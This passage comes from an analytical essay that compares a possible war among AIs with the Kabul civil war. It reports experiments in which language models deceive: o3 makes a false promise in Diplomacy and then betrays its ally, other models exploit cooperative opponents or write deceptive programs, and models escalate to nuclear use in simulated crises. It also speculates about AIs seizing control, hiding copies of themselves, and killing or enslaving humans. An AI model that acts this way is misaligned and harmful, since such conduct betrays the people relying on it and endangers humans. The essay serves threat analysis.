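Researchers have begun to put AI systems in situations where they can bargain, threaten and cheat. *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (Alex Duffy, Every, 2025) describes the closest parallel to Kabul. In Diplomacy, a board game, seven powers fight over Europe. The players negotiate freely and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing enforces their promises. Duffy's team tested 18 language models, seven to a game. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning, so OpenAI's o3 organised a coalition against it. To persuade Gemini's ally, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, to join, o3 promised a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. Once the coalition had stopped Gemini, o3 eliminated Claude and won.

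This common-enemy coalition broke up after it had succeeded, but this was a single game, and the rules required one winner. Players who know that only one of them can win are bound to turn on each other eventually. The game shows that a language model can make a false promise to hold an alliance together, but it is little evidence of how AIs would behave if they could divide the prize.

Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros used a simpler game in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any one round by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments against standard strategies, and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. A match lasts ten rounds on average when that chance is 10%, but usually ends after one when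 it is 75%, which leaves little time to punish a cheat. In nearly 32,000 written explanations, the models reasoned about how long the match would last and what their opponent would do. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even where it was disastrous for them. Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to cooperate again after an opponent cheated.

With the usual payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation only if there is at least a 50% chance of another round. An AI that expected a rival to become unbeatable soon would have few later chances to punish a betrayal, much like a player in a very short match.

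Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose to give in or withdraw, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in games with a deadline. That fits the bargaining theory's account of closing windows of opportunity, though a model told that a game is about to end may just be trying to win it.

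Code inspection has also had a small trial. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models play by submitting short programs, which could take account of the opponent's program. Some of the programs cooperated, but others were deceptive, so being able to read a rival's code did not guarantee honesty. A treaty between AIs would have to verify the systems themselves, which are not much like the short programs they wrote.

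The models in these experiments were playing roles assigned by researchers, for payoffs that meant nothing outside the game. They could not grow stronger, build a successor or cease to exist. Developers have since released much more capable systems. The results are good evidence against the idea that AI systems will automatically cooperate with each other, but they don't show how often AIs with real power and goals of their own would choose war.

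### How long would the war last?

The war for Kabul lasted more than four years because neither side could win and foreign patrons resupplied the losers. AIs would presumably settle the matter sooner, since they can act and improve much faster. The writer A. Nobody imagines an attack that takes seconds. Alexander expects all the factional struggles he describes to fit into three or four years, after which the AIs would be too far beyond humans for such stories to apply.

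Rapid growth creates a dominant system only if some systems grow faster than others. Suppose that two systems start with equal strength, and one doubles its strength every twelve months and the other every six. After 19 months, the faster one will be three times as strong as the slower one, which is Krause's standard for dominance. If the doubling times are twelve and eleven months, reaching that ratio will take more than 17 years. Wu suggests that AIs that could copy each other's discoveries might grow at nearly the same rate for a long time.

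Dominance might not end the war either. Massoud held out in the mountains for three years after the Taliban had become much stronger. A defeated AI might similarly hold out through copies hidden on computers that the winner had not found. It might need very little to survive, though A. Nobody points out that it would have to devote most of its effort to hiding while the winner kept growing. The result would probably be a long pursuit with little fighting, much less destructive than the earlier battle between equals.

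If humans had lost control everywhere, there would be no close equivalent of Pakistan or Iran. An AI that lost its factories and power stations could not get more from a neighbouring state, so defeats would weaken it in a way that they did not weaken Hekmatyar. This difference suggests a shorter war than the one in Kabul. But there would also be no outsider to guarantee a settlement the way the United States did after 2001.

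Patrons would reappear if the AIs' victory over humans were incomplete. In the AI Futures Project scenario, more than a dozen governments run Agent-4 on their own computers because they fear American domination. Some put it in charge of their weapons. Human states that still had electricity and chips could use them to keep a losing AI in the war if they feared its enemy more.

### People caught in the war

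Peace among the AIs would not necessarily protect humans. In *AI 2027*, the AIs never fight each other, and their joint successor kills almost everyone. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that if AIs kept the peace among themselves through law, and the same law covered humans, people might keep their property and live comfortably on it. Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace, and would have no reason to extend any to humans. People might therefore be safer among AIs that were too divided to merge but still willing to live under common rules.

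If the AIs did fight, the damage to people could be enormous even if no AI wished them harm. Goldstein, writing about attacks by humans, notes that data centres may be inside cities, so destroying them would also kill large numbers of civilians. An AI attacking a rival's computers would do the same damage. Power supplies would be another target. When Hekmatyar's forces and their allies cut off the power station at Sarobi in 1992, Kabul lost its water as well as its electricity, and modern cities depend on electricity far more than Kabul did.

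Human armies sometimes spare the other side's civilians because they want their own spared. Goldstein argues that this restraint depends on symmetry, and that AIs may have no civilians to protect. Two warring AIs would be in symmetrical positions, and might agree not to attack power stations or factories that both hoped to use. Such an agreement would benefit people only incidentally. Biological weapons could not harm the rival AI directly, but they could harm people who were repairing its equipment.

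Some AIs might value people a little, and Alexander hopes that a faction of such AIs could win humans legal status in whatever order followed. In a war, however, that faction's protection could endanger people, because a rival that knew the faction cared about humans could take them hostage to put pressure on it. Kabul's factions seized civilians just for belonging to the same ethnic group as a rival party.

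Many residents of Kabul could leave the city, but if AIs were fighting over the whole world, people might have nowhere to go. In Wu's worst case, which does not require a war, the AIs keep people as slaves for as long as they are useful, then do nothing to stop famine or disease.
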